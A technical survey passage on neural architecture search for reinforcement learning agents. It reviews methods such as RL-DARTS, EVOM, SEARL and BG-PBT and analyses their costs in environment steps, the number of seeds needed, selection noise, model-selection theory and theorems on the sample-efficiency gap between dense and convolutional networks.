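The choice of games favours this conclusion, because Dodgeball and Maze are the two games where random search fell furthest behind the searched cells in the single-game results for Rainbow. On half of the other 14 games, random search scored higher. The 100 cells show that a random design can be very poor, which was seldom true in the image-classification spaces. One likely reason is that this search space offered small parts (a convolution and two types of unit) instead of ready-made combinations, so many random cells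 made little sense.

#### Supernets that failed

Miao and colleagues also disabled parts of the supernet to see what it depended on. The standard operations end in a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without the ReLUs, the supernet's score on Dodgeball with PPO fell from 7 to 1.9. In a test with Rainbow, they fixed all the operations at equal shares and the score fell from 3.1 to 0.9, so adjusting the shares during the search was useful.

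Some searches also failed without interference. Of two supernets trained on Dodgeball, one learned the game, and its cell resembled an ordinary hand-designed block of 3 by 3 convolutions and ReLUs. The other did not learn, and its cell also failed when trained from scratch because it contained so many tanh units, which pass on very little gradient near their limits. According to Miao and colleagues, such failed runs are common in reinforcement learning. A careful user would therefore have to run the search several times.

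Even the successful searches found little that was new. On Dodgeball, the PPO supernet gave most of the weight to a 3 by 3 convolution followed by a ReLU, which IMPALA-CNN already used. This was the right choice, because after training on 200 levels, IMPALA-CNN scored 10.2 on new levels with its 3 by 3 filters and 5.9 when Miao and colleagues replaced them with 5 by 5 ones.

On several simulated robot tasks with camera images, RL-DARTS found better encoders than a smaller baseline, a plain network with four convolutional layers. According to *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026), researchers still usually apply gradient-based search in reinforcement learning to image input and retrain the chosen design from scratch after the search.

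### Weight sharing on two Atari games

Mazyavkina, Moustafa and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing the Neural Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used search spaces small enough that they could train every architecture and check how good a search's choice was. One space had 25 designs and the other 32, which differed only in the sizes of their convolutional filters. Each agent trained with PPO for 10 million steps on Breakout or Freeway. The researchers tested ENAS and a simpler method called SPOS, which trains a supernet on randomly chosen candidates. ENAS, SPOS and random search each picked three designs for full training.

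On Breakout, ENAS beat random choice in the smaller space, and the searches found better designs than the standard hand-designed Atari network. In the larger space, SPOS had the best average reward, at 39.9, but its spread across four searches was 41.0. Random choice averaged 33.1 with a spread of 29.5, so the results are only weak evidence that SPOS is better. On Freeway, the searches had no clear benefit.

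Mazyavkina and colleagues also tried larger spaces, with up to nine convolutional layers, and the results were close to those of random search. This is a serious limitation because a search method is useful when there are too many designs to train them all, and the smaller space had only 25.

### Language models as designers: EVOM

A different approach is to measure the return of every candidate directly and have a language model propose the designs. Zhang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *EVOM*, did this for two simulated walkers, the four-legged ant and a two-legged "half-cheetah". The language model writes the actor and the critic together as a program, so it can use any layers and connections it likes. The search works as follows:

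1. The language model writes 16 programs from a description of the task.
2. Each program trains with PPO for 100,000 steps, and its average return over three episodes becomes its score. A program that crashes gets −1,000.
3. The language model writes 16 new programs, half by changing one good design and half by combining two.
4. The new programs train in the same way, and the best 16 of the old and new programs survive.

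After 20 generations, the best design trains from scratch for 5 million steps. The table shows the average return and standard deviation over three runs. The main experiments used the language model DeepSeek V4.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed network | 2,517 ± 366 | 1,691 ± 495 |
| Random search with the same language model | 988 ± 3 | 3,613 ± 1,953 |
| EVOM, 16 programs per generation | 4,652 ± 747 | 5,381 ± 1,358 |
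| EVOM with Claude Opus 4.7 | 4,720 ± 770 | 4,446 ± 738 |
| EVOM with Qwen3.6 Plus | 3,965 ± 1,128 | 4,207 ± 1,023 |
| EVOM, 8 programs per generation | 2,236 ± 972 | 2,341 ± 1,380 |
| EVOM, 32 programs per generation | 2,988 ± 1,083 | 2,798 ± 304 |

Searches with three different language models all achieved large gains over the hand-designed network, but that network was a weak baseline. It was the default in a popular software library and had two dense layers of 64 units each. The winning design for the ant had residual paths and normalization, and the one for the half-cheetah was a deeper, wider network with layer normalization. The hand-designed SimBa block has much the same components. Zhang and colleagues did not test a hand-designed network with these components, so their results cannot show whether the search found anything better than a standard modern design.

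Doubling the population to 32 made the final agents much worse, even though a larger population should give the search more good designs to choose from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that noise in the short training runs was the cause. As more designs are given noisy scores, the highest score is more likely to be due to luck. The short runs, only 2% as long as the final training, may also favour designs that learn quickly.

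Random search's result on the ant task may be an example. The ant earns 1 point per step just for staying upright, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. A return of 988 with almost no variation would fit an ant that stands nearly still. A design that quickly learns to stand could do well in a training run of 100,000 steps, even if it never learns to walk.

### Sharing experience: SEARL

EVOM discards each candidate's experience after scoring that candidate. SEARL, introduced by Franke, Köhler and colleagues (2020) in *Sample-Efficient Automated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead trains all the candidates from one shared replay buffer. Sharing a buffer works for off-policy methods, and the main tests used TD3 on five simulated robot tasks.

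SEARL trains 20 agents at the same time, each of which starts with a single layer of 128 units. It repeats this cycle:

1. Every agent acts for at least one episode and at least 250 steps. Its average return is its score, and its experience goes into the shared buffer.
2. The best agent survives. To fill each of the other 19 places, SEARL draws three agents at random and copies the best of them.
3. Each agent undergoes one random change, or none. The change can add noise to the policy's weights, switch the type of unit, enlarge a network or alter the learning rates.
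4. Every agent trains on samples from the shared buffer.

When SEARL enlarges a layer, it keeps the trained weights and gives the new units small weights, so the agent does not have to restart training. It can add 16, 32 or 64 units to a layer, or add a new layer.

The comparison counts every environment step from the moment work on a new task begins, as Franke and colleagues recommend for all such studies. Researchers often show only the best agent's learning curve and leave out the steps used to find that agent. By this count, a random search over 20 configurations with a million steps each used 20 million steps, as did a population of 20 agents that did not share experience.

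SEARL used 2 million steps in total. It matched the returns of the methods it was compared with in up to ten times fewer steps, and its final performance was as good or better on four of the five tasks. It did worse on the fifth, Reacher, perhaps because the episodes are very short and TD3 benefits there from more frequent updates. Franke and colleagues estimate that SEARL needs only about twice as many steps as a single TD3 run with already tuned settings.

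Most of this advantage comes from sharing experience. When Franke and colleagues switched off one part of the method at a time, performance fell most without the shared buffer. Without changes in network size, returns fell on HalfCheetah but rose on Walker2D, another walking task. SEARL is therefore good evidence that a search can use experience efficiently, but weaker evidence that searching over architectures is worthwhile. The search could also change only the size of dense layers and the type of unit, so it had no way to introduce locality or symmetry.

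The approach also worked with Rainbow on five Atari games, where it learned from far fewer steps than a random search over ten configurations. Franke and colleagues do not expect a similar reduction in steps for on-policy methods such as PPO.

### Passing on behaviour: BG-PBT

On-policy agents that cannot share experience can still share what they have learned. In *population-based training*, several agents learn in parallel, and the worst one periodically copies the weights of a better one. This normally requires all the agents to have the same architecture, since weights from one architecture do not fit another. Wan and colleagues' BG-PBT avoids this requirement through *distillation*, in which a new network learns to imitate the actions of an old one.

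BG-PBT trains eight PPO agents for a period called a generation. The next generation begins after 40 million steps on most tasks, or sooner if returns stop improving, and it introduces new architectures. Each new network trains with the loss

L = L_PPO + c · KL(π_old ‖ π_new)

The KL term measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from those of the best old agent. The factor c starts at 5 and falls to zero, so the new agent at first mostly imitates the old one and later learns from reward alone. BG-PBT starts 24 new networks at each change of generation and drops the weaker ones early until eight are left.

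The search uses a statistical model of earlier results to choose some of the new architectures, along with nine training settings. The architectures are all dense networks that differ in width, in depth and in whether they use spectral normalization, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input.

The table compares BG-PBT with two alternatives on seven tasks in the Brax simulator. The tuned PPO agent comes from the developers of Brax, who used different software. The middle column is BG-PBT with the default networks and no distillation. Higher scores are better, and the figures after ± are standard errors over seven seeds.

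| Task | Tuned PPO | BG-PBT without architecture search | Full BG-PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,853 ± 676 | 9,352 ± 402 | 10,349 ± 326 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,037 ± 236 | 9,483 ± 626 | 13,450 ± 551 |
| Humanoid | 9,109 ± 987 | 10,359 ± 647 | 9,171 ± 748 |
| Hopper | 120 ± 43 | 2,511 ± 154 | 2,569 ± 293 |
| Reacher | −189.3 ± 43.7 | −17.6 ± 0.8 | −19.2 ± 0.9 |
| Fetch | 14.0 ± 0.2 | 7.3 ± 0.8 | 9.4 ± 0.7 |
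| UR5e | 5.2 ± 0.2 | 9.0 ± 0.8 | 10.7 ± 0.6 |

The version without architecture search already achieved much of the improvement over tuned PPO. Changing the architectures helped on four tasks, made almost no difference on Hopper, and was associated with lower returns on Humanoid and Reacher. Only the gain on HalfCheetah is large compared with the variation between seeds. On Fetch, the tuned PPO agent beat the versions with and without architecture search.

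Two further tests on Ant and HalfCheetah help separate the effects of distillation and architecture. Performance dropped sharply when each generation imitated the last but kept the same architecture. When the new architectures were random, BG-PBT did surprisingly well. Wan and colleagues take this as evidence that different stages of training favour different networks. But it also suggests that choosing architectures carefully added less than having a variety of them, while weak agents still copied strong ones.

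BG-PBT needs a lot of experience. The budget of 150 million steps appears to apply to each agent, because Wan and colleagues say that 50 full runs of that length use up to six times the resources of their method. The eight agents together would then have taken about 1.2 billion steps. The full version also used extra steps for distillation, so the comparison with the version without architecture search is not quite equal. In a separate test with roughly half the budget, BG-PBT still matched or beat the older population methods.

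#### A driving agent

*Robust Evolutionary Multi-Objective Network Architecture Search for Reinforcement Learning (EMNAS-RL)* (2025) also passes on behaviour between generations, in a search for networks that drive a simulated car. The networks of each new generation begin by imitating the recorded actions of the previous generation's best agent. The search evolves the convolutional layers that process the camera image, and it favours small, fast networks as well as ones that earn a high reward.

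Acharya Adde and Gottschalk extended this system to search over four PPO settings alongside the architecture: batch size, learning rate, discount factor and the number of steps per rollout. They report higher rewards and smaller networks than with architecture search alone. This fits the results of BG-PBT, where better training settings also brought large gains.

When candidates start by imitating a teacher, the search measures how well each architecture can copy and refine an existing policy. The architectures might rank differently if they learned from scratch.

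### Switching networks within one run: NAS-DQN

Rahmani, Tayefi and colleagues (2025), in *An Integrated Approach to Neural Architecture Search for Deep Q-Networks*, use a single agent instead of a population. The agent, NAS-DQN, learns to balance a pendulum and may change its network every 200 episodes. Its controller picks from 27 configurations, which combine two to four layers, 32 to 128 units per layer and three types of unit. The controller either picks at random or favours configurations that have scored well so far. After a switch, the new network keeps whatever weights fit, and the agent deletes three quarters of its stored experience.

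Rahmani and colleagues compared NAS-DQN with three fixed networks and with an agent that switched architectures at random, using three seeds of 2,000 episodes each. They report that NAS-DQN learned about three times as fast as the fixed networks and ten times as fast as the random switcher. From this they conclude that adapting the architecture is "not merely beneficial but necessary" for the best sample efficiency in reinforcement learning.

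Showing that architecture search is necessary would require evidence that no fixed network does as well, but the experiment tests only three of the 27 networks in the search space, all with the same type of unit. A run of 2,000 episodes lasts 400,000 steps, so training all 27 with three seeds each would take about 32 million steps of a very simple simulation. That would answer the question for this pendulum but not for other tasks, and SimBa's results on 51 tasks show that one fixed design can work well across many of them.

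The size of the reported effect is also hard to explain. With a switch every 200 episodes, a run can include at most ten designs, which gives the controller very little to learn from. The probability of a random choice falls by only 5% at each switch, so after nine switches it is still nearly two thirds of its starting value. Unless that probability started low, NAS-DQN chose many of its designs at random, like the agent it beat. That agent was slower than the fixed networks according to the paper's reported learning speeds, but in a figure caption, it is well ahead of them in the final episodes.

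### The missing comparison

In most of these studies, people made the larger design decisions in advance, such as using convolution for an image encoder and dense layers for a robot controller, and the search chose among sizes, filters and types of unit. *LLM-Driven Composite Neural Architecture Search for Multi-Source RL State Encoding* (2025) is similar, although a language model makes the choices. For a traffic-control agent, the designers divided the network into separate parts for time, traffic and sequence data, and the language model set dimensions such as the width and depth of each part. EVOM is the main exception because its programs can contain almost anything, but it still arrived at familiar components.

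The studies also compare their searches with different kinds of opponent, and they do not all count steps in the same way.

| Method | Main hand-designed rival | Same total number of steps? |
|---|---|---|
| RL-DARTS | IMPALA-CNN, a strong network from 2018 | No, the search steps are extra |
| EVOM | Two layers of 64 units | No, only the final training is equal |
| SEARL | TD3 with settings tuned on other tasks | Yes, on the task itself |
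| BG-PBT | Default Brax networks | No, several agents and distillation use more |
| NAS-DQN | Three small dense networks | Yes |

The SEARL experiment comes closest to a fair test. Franke and colleagues held out each of five tasks in turn. They tuned TD3 on the other four, using 2 million steps in total, and then ran it for 2 million steps on the held-out task. SEARL ran for 2 million steps on the held-out task with no earlier tuning. It did better than TD3 on three tasks, equally well on one and slightly worse on one. But this was four years before SimBa, and TD3's networks had neither residual connections nor normalization.

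None of these studies compares architecture search with a strong modern general-purpose network at equal total environment steps. For EVOM, such a comparison would give PPO a SimBa-style network and the same total number of steps, roughly 34 million for the search plus 5 million for the final training. PPO's extra 34 million steps could go to longer runs, more seeds or tuning the learning rate. EVOM's best designs would then have to outperform this baseline.

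## What a search costs in environment steps and computing time

If an outer loop trains every candidate separately, the number of environment steps it uses is

total steps = K × n × b + F × m × B

The first part of the step count covers proxy evaluations of K candidates, with n seeds each and b steps per evaluation. The second part covers full-budget training of F finalists, with m seeds each and B steps per run. Episodes that only test an agent add further steps.

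EVOM, the search in which a language model writes the networks, began with 16 candidates and added 16 in each of 20 generations, so K was 336. Each candidate trained once for 100,000 steps, for a total of 33.6 million, or 6.7 times as many as one full training run of 5 million. Testing each candidate for three episodes of at most 1,000 steps added up to about 1 million more, and the three final training runs added 15 million. Proxy evaluation kept the total far below the 1.68 billion steps needed to train all 336 candidates in full. But a robot that acts 20 times a second would still need about 19 days of continuous operation for the search's 33.6 million training steps.

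The same formula gives the cost of tuning a fixed network, with K as the number of settings tried. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a tuning budget of 250 trials per learning algorithm, with up to 5 million steps per trial. That is at most 1.25 billion steps per algorithm, though the procedure stopped weak trials early.

Skipping this tuning can distort a comparison. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) lowered a single PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1. On a block-pushing task, this raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a method that had previously outscored them. If an architecture search beats an untuned network, the network's poor settings may therefore explain the whole difference.

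### How many seeds a comparison needs

EVOM gave each candidate one seed. Suppose that two designs differ by Δ in their true average return, and that single runs vary around each average with a standard deviation of σ. After n runs of each design, the difference between the two measured averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). The better design comes out ahead 95% of the time if Δ is 1.645 times as large as this, which means

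n ≈ 2 × 1.645² × σ²/Δ²

EVOM's final ant agents had a standard deviation of about 750. With σ = 750 and a gap of 500 points, the formula gives 12.2, so each design needs 13 seeds. With one seed each, the better design scores higher only 68% of the time. Training all 336 candidates with 13 seeds each would take 437 million steps, the equivalent of 87 full training runs. These estimates are rough because the 750 comes from three full-length runs, and both the spread and the gap may be smaller after 100,000 steps.

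Showing that one design is better than another takes more seeds than choosing between them. A common standard allows a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist and a 20% risk of missing a real one. Under this standard, 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 replaces 1.645 in the formula, and the number of seeds rises from 13 to 36.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares two versions of the learning method DDPG on the half-cheetah task. With five seeds each, their average returns were 3,523 and 4,905. Returns varied so much between runs that a standard statistical test on five seeds of each would miss a gap of this size 51% of the time. With ten seeds of each, it would miss the gap 19% of the time.

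Small samples can also make identical algorithms appear different. When Colas and colleagues compared DDPG with itself, using five seeds per group, they found a statistically significant difference. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), ten runs of another algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five, gave clearly different learning curves. A pilot study with few seeds can underestimate σ. In one example from Colas and colleagues, this error would lead a researcher to plan 7 seeds when the comparison needs 17.

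In a recent measurement with many more runs, Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe reinforcement learning methods and plain PPO on eight tasks, with 20 seeds each. The 95% confidence interval for the final score was, on average, about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it narrowed only slowly after that. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to have similar scores. On the hardest tasks, it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds because some runs never learned a useful policy.

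Some kinds of reinforcement learning are less noisy. For agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data, *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports a standard deviation between seeds of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points of success. Fixed data probably help, because an agent that starts badly cannot then collect worse experience. Even so, with a standard deviation of 5 points, choosing correctly between two designs takes six seeds each if they are 5 points apart and 34 each if they are 2 points apart.

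Giving both designs the same seeds and comparing them seed by seed can reduce the number of runs. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that this helps if the designs tend to do well on the same seeds and makes no difference if their results are unrelated. If the results had a correlation of 0.5, the example would need 7 seeds instead of 13. The saving may be small in architecture search, since networks of different shapes get different starting weights from the same seed and soon collect different experience.

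Many studies do not measure this variation. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, found no discussion of multiple training runs in 38 of them.

### The best of 336 candidates

A search makes the noise problem worse because it picks the highest of many scores. If all 336 EVOM candidates were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the highest score would be about 2.9 standard deviations above the average. With σ = 750, the winner would seem about 2,200 points better than a typical candidate.

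Retraining the winner with new seeds, as Zhang and colleagues did, removes this illusion from the final result, but it does not recover a better design that the search rejected because of an unlucky run. EVOM's selection rule may add to the problem because surviving candidates keep their old scores, so a lucky one can stay in the population for a long time. Regularized evolution avoids this by removing the oldest candidate.

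Now suppose that the candidates really do differ, and that their true returns have a standard deviation τ of 500. If m(K) is the expected maximum of K standard normal values, the winner's true advantage over the average candidate is

τ² / √(τ² + σ²/n) × m(K)

With 336 candidates and one seed each, the winner scores about 2,600 points above average, but its true advantage is about 800. The table shows the effect of dividing the same 336 short runs among fewer candidates, with more seeds each.

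| Candidates | Seeds for each | Winner's true advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 336 | 1 | 810 |
| 168 | 2 | 920 |
| 84 | 4 | 980 |
| 42 | 8 | 960 |
| 21 | 16 | 880 |

With these numbers, a search should try about a quarter as many designs and train each one four times. The best balance between number of designs and runs per design depends on how much designs differ compared with the noise, which nobody knows before the search. The calculation also treats candidates as independent, whereas an evolutionary search derives new ones from the best earlier ones.

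This simple model does not support Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that noise explains why EVOM did worse with a population of 32 than with 16. The larger population raises K to 672, but the expected maximum rises only from 2.9 to 3.1 standard deviations. The winner's apparent lead overstates its true advantage by more, but the true advantage also rises slightly, from about 810 to 870 points. In the experiment, the final return instead fell by about 1,700 points on the ant and 2,600 on the half-cheetah.

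Noise could still do harm if some designs have much more erratic scores than others, because a larger pool would then contain more erratic designs with a chance of a very high score. The short runs may also favour the wrong designs. The paper describes three final training runs for each setting but apparently only one search, so the difference may also be due to chance, such as a lucky search with 16. Repeating each search several times would help to separate these explanations.

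### When short runs favour the wrong design

Running more seeds reduces noise but doesn't correct the bias that comes from short runs. If a design learns quickly and then stops improving, 100 short runs will measure its early lead more precisely without showing that the lead is misleading. EVOM's short proxy runs carry this risk.

Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, give an example of early results misleading a search. They trained five PPO agents with different learning rates on simulated robot tasks, and a selector chose which agent would act and learn in each episode. One selector, UCB, is a standard rule for choosing among options whose average rewards stay fixed. It did best at first but stopped improving because it had committed to a learning rate that worked well only early on. Selectors that kept trying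 the other agents eventually did better. The test covered learning rates and used three seeds, but a search over architectures could similarly reject one that learns slowly at first.

A supernet is another kind of proxy, and its reliability varies from game to game. In the RL-DARTS experiments, Miao and colleagues compared each supernet's reward with the reward of the architecture they extracted from it. The two rewards were closely related on the Procgen games Ninja and Coinrun but differed widely on Dodgeball. They also trained architectures taken from different points in a search. Later architectures were generally better on Starpilot, but progress was less steady on some other games.

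The final test can also mislead if it is too small. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on training language models with reinforcement learning, mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. EVOM scored each candidate on three episodes. More test episodes would better estimate each trained agent's performance and take much less computation than another training run, but they would not show how the design performs with other seeds.

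Researchers can choose the length of a training run by experiment. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tried longer and longer runs on a few data sets and used the shortest length at which rewards levelled off. This guards against stopping too early, but it loses most of the computing time that a short proxy run would save.

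A more direct check would train some candidates for both the short and the full length and compare the two rankings. Full-length runs of 20 EVOM candidates, with one seed each, would take 100 million steps, three times as many as the whole search. Stopping weak candidates early, as in the penetration-testing study, takes fewer steps. That study compared each trial with the median of earlier trials at a similar stage, so it could still stop a candidate that improves slowly at first.

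### What candidates can share

Candidates can share weights, experience or a fast simulator. The savings differ:

| Shared resource | Does it save environment steps? | Does it save computing? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through a supernet | Yes, compared with training each candidate separately | Yes, although each step costs more |
| Experience, through a replay buffer | Yes, for off-policy methods | Less, because every agent still has to train |
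| A parallel simulator | No | It mainly shortens the waiting time |
| A recorded data set | Yes, training needs no new steps | No |

RL-DARTS trains one supernet for 25 million steps, however many architectures it contains, and then uses more steps to train the chosen architecture. Each supernet step is slower than a step with an ordinary network because the data pass through all the candidate operations. With PPO, the supernet took 2.5 GPU-days to complete its 25 million steps, while the hand-designed network took one. With Rainbow, the supernet took 1.5 GPU-days and the hand-designed network took 0.5.

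This affects the comparison with random search, which took about as much computing time as the supernet but three times as many environment steps, because it trained three cells for 25 million steps each. Equal computing time is the fairer test for someone with a fast simulator, but RL-DARTS had a larger advantage for someone training on a robot, because it used fewer steps.

The shared replay buffer in SEARL reduced the environment steps by a factor of ten compared with a random search, but each of the 20 agents still made about a million updates to its weights, about as many as in the random search. Franke and colleagues still expect SEARL to need somewhat less computation, because it simulates fewer steps and its networks start small.

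Parallel simulation reduces the computing time per step but not the number of steps. On one modern graphics processor, the CRAX simulator reached about a million steps per second on two tasks and 340,000 on a humanoid task. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full evaluation, with trillions of steps, took two weeks and would have taken close to a year on the older simulator they used for comparison. This speed makes it possible to use enough seeds, but it doesn't help a search on physical equipment.

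A fast simulator can also make sharing experience between candidates less useful. In the CRAX tests, off-policy methods performed about as well as on-policy ones but ran at a third of the speed. When steps take almost no time, it may be quicker to let each candidate collect its own experience.

If a large set of recorded experience already exists, a search can train any number of candidates on it without further interaction with the environment, but the training still takes computing time. Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 agents on 114 recorded data sets, which took nearly a million GPU-hours, or about six per agent.

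Testing the trained agents still takes environment steps, though perhaps not many. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulated a search over 60 configurations of an agent that moves through a maze. After 35 evaluations, the search found configurations that succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 84% after 200. These evaluation counts exclude training, and the configurations differed in three settings of the method rather than in architecture.

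### Choosing among many candidates in theory

For finished predictors, a long list of candidates adds surprisingly little to the cost. Suppose that K image classifiers are ready and a researcher tests them on N new photographs. A standard result guarantees that all K measured error rates are within ε of the true ones, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, one classifier needs 738 photographs and 336 classifiers need 1,902. The number of photographs grows only with the logarithm of K because every classifier can use the same ones. The guarantee assumes that the photographs are a random sample and were not used in training the classifiers.

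Agents in an environment often cannot share test data like this. In a *bandit* problem, the simplest case, a learner repeatedly picks one option and sees only that option's reward, from which it may learn nothing about the others.

A further difficulty in reinforcement learning is that an agent's sequence of actions determines what it sees. If a task offers two actions per step and an agent chooses between them at random, its choices will match those of a given deterministic policy for 30 steps in a row about once in a billion attempts. *Importance sampling*, which reweights one agent's experience to estimate how another would do, then has very little usable data. Afshar and Pacchiano suggest it as a way for candidates to share data, but leave the analysis to future work.

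*Online Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2020) points out that a badly chosen model can also make its own faults hard to detect. If a network represents two different situations identically, its performance may look good by its own estimates even when a better policy exists. The agent may also never reach the states that would expose the mistake, since some rewards appear only after a particular sequence of actions.

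*Online model selection* means choosing among learners while they are still learning. Researchers usually evaluate it by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with following the best policy from the start. Regret suits a robot or a chemical plant, where bad episodes during the search do real damage. In a simulator, only the quality of the final agent matters, so regret can overstate the harm from trying poor designs.

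An early approach was to keep the estimated regret of all candidates about equal, which automatically gives poor learners fewer turns. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan (2020), in *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection*, showed that this can come close to the best candidate's regret, but only if the selector has a good upper bound on that regret in advance. Nobody has such a bound for a new architecture on an unfamiliar problem. *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (2023) removes much of this difficulty by using the regret that candidates actually incur. A selector from this line of work, D³RB, gives each candidate i a number dᵢ that estimates how badly it learns, and repeats four steps:

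1. Pick the candidate with the lowest value of dᵢ√nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of turns it has had.
2. Let it act for one episode and learn from the result.
3. Check whether its average reward is too far below another candidate's to be explained by chance and normal learning.
4. If so, double dᵢ, which makes the selector choose it less often.

Afshar and Pacchiano used D³RB to choose among three network architectures on four Atari games. D³RB did about as well as the best architecture trained alone, but that architecture received only 41% to 58% of the episodes. The remaining episodes went to networks that the researchers would discard.

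With hundreds of candidates, the waste could be much greater. According to Afshar and Pacchiano's analysis, a candidate's share of the episodes is proportional to 1/d², where d is now its true regret divided by the square root of its number of turns. If one of 336 architectures has half the d of each of the others, it gets four times as many turns as each of them, but only 1.2% of the total.

Their guarantee for the total regret over T episodes with M candidates is

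regret = O(d⋆M√T + d⋆²√(MT))

where d⋆ describes the best candidate and O( ) leaves out constant factors. The first term is proportional to M, whereas the test on photographs depended only on a logarithm. Afshar and Pacchiano state that the bound matches a lower limit proved by Marinov and Zimmert in 2021, yet they also describe better dependence on M as an open question for reinforcement learning. The linear growth is therefore a property of the current guarantee, and may not be unavoidable.

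Marinov and Zimmert showed that some cost of selection is unavoidable. Answering a question from Foster and colleagues, they proved that a bandit learner that observes a situation before each choice cannot, in general, match the best guarantee for the right set of policies without knowing which set is right. The same limit applies to Corral, an earlier selector that shifts turns toward candidates with better results.

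These results treat candidates as sealed units that learn only from their own turns. With more knowledge of the problem, one set of data can serve them all. FLAMBE, an algorithm published by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues in 2020, assumes that the environment has *low rank*, meaning that the probability of each next state has the form

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)

where φ and μ are lists of d numbers. The learner knows a set of possible φ and μ functions that contains the correct ones, but not which they are. FLAMBE explores widely enough that the same experience can test every possibility, and the steps it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. They also grow with d, the number of actions and the length of an episode, and the guaranteed totals are far too large to use as a practical budget.

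Each candidate in FLAMBE is a complete representation with all its weights fixed. An architecture contains one candidate for each setting of its weights, so even a single architecture may contain an enormous number of them. FLAMBE also assumes that some other procedure can find the candidate that best fits the data. The logarithm therefore applies to environment steps, and the computation needed to find a good network may still be very large.

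## What a general-purpose network pays to learn structure that could be built in

Using one general-purpose network avoids an architecture search, but the network has to learn whatever structure a better-matched architecture would have built in, which can take more examples, more computation or both. A theorem gives a minimum number of extra examples that dense networks need on certain tasks. The evidence for newer networks is experimental, and results conflict on whether the extra data or computation needed shrinks as networks and data sets grow.

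### A proven gap between dense and convolutional networks

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, constructed a task that is easy for a convolutional network and hard for a dense one. Each input is a list of d numbers, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The label shows which half of the list has more "energy":

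label = sign(sum of squares in the first half − sum of squares in the second half)

According to the theorem, a dense network needs on the order of d² examples to get below a certain fixed error rate. A two-layer convolutional network can reach any chosen error rate with a number of examples that does not depend on d. The result holds for dense networks of any depth and width, assuming that training uses ordinary gradient descent, with or without momentum and L2 regularization, and that the first layer starts from random Gaussian weights.

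A related theorem in the same paper gives explicit numbers. Here the network has to learn a weighted sum of the squared inputs, with unknown weights. A dense network needs at least

d(d + 3)/2 × (1 − ε) − 1

examples, where ε is the remaining squared error as a share of the average squared output. A convolutional network needs at most d. With 64 inputs, as on an 8 by 8 board, and an error of 10%, that is at least 1,929 examples against at most 64.

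The proof uses a symmetry of the training process. Suppose two people train the same dense network on the same data, but the second person first applies the same rotation in d-dimensional space to every input. A rotation mixes the d numbers together but preserves all lengths and angles.

1. A unit in the first layer responds only to a weighted sum of its inputs. If the weights and the inputs rotate together, the sum stays the same.
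2. The two networks therefore make the same errors, and their updates differ only by the rotation. They continue to match after every update.
3. Gaussian starting weights favour no direction, so the rotated starting weights are as likely as the original ones.

Training a dense network therefore works equally well on the original task and on every rotated version of it. To succeed on the original task, training needs enough examples to distinguish it from the rotated versions. Describing a rotation takes d(d − 1)/2 numbers, and each label provides at most one bit of information. The inputs provide no information about the rotation because their normal distribution is the same in every direction, so the number of examples needed grows with d².

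The argument does not apply to the convolutional network, because its architecture uses the order of the inputs. It slides one short filter along the list, pools the results within blocks and adds up the blocks, so it has only a few weights to learn however long the list is.

The theorem does not cover Adam, the optimiser in many reinforcement learning agents, because Adam scales the update for each weight separately, which breaks the rotational symmetry. For Adam, Li and colleagues prove a weaker result on a different task. The input is a row of d pixels, all black except for two white ones, and the network must tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or separated by one pixel. To reach an error rate of at most 1/8 with probability 7/8, a dense network needs at least d/10 examples, while a convolutional network needs at most five. These bounds are seven and five examples for 64 pixels,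 but 706 and five for 7,056 pixels, the number in an 84 by 84 game screen.

These theorems also assume independent examples from a fixed source, whereas an agent's steps are correlated and change with its policy. The theorems describe tasks chosen to suit convolution and give no estimate for an ordinary game or robot. Li and colleagues found a clear gap on real photographs, but the label was again artificial, recording whether the first colour channel was stronger than the second. Even dense networks with 10,000 units per layer did worse than small convolutional ones.

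### Structure that networks learn from data

In the hard task, the inputs contain no hint about which numbers belong together. Photographs and game screens contain many, since neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same object. Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt showed in 2022 that such hints can be enough for a dense network to learn part of a convolution's structure, in the form of local filters that together cover the whole input. The filters appeared when the inputs had sharp edges, but not when the inputs were Gaussian with the same correlations between pairs of pixels.

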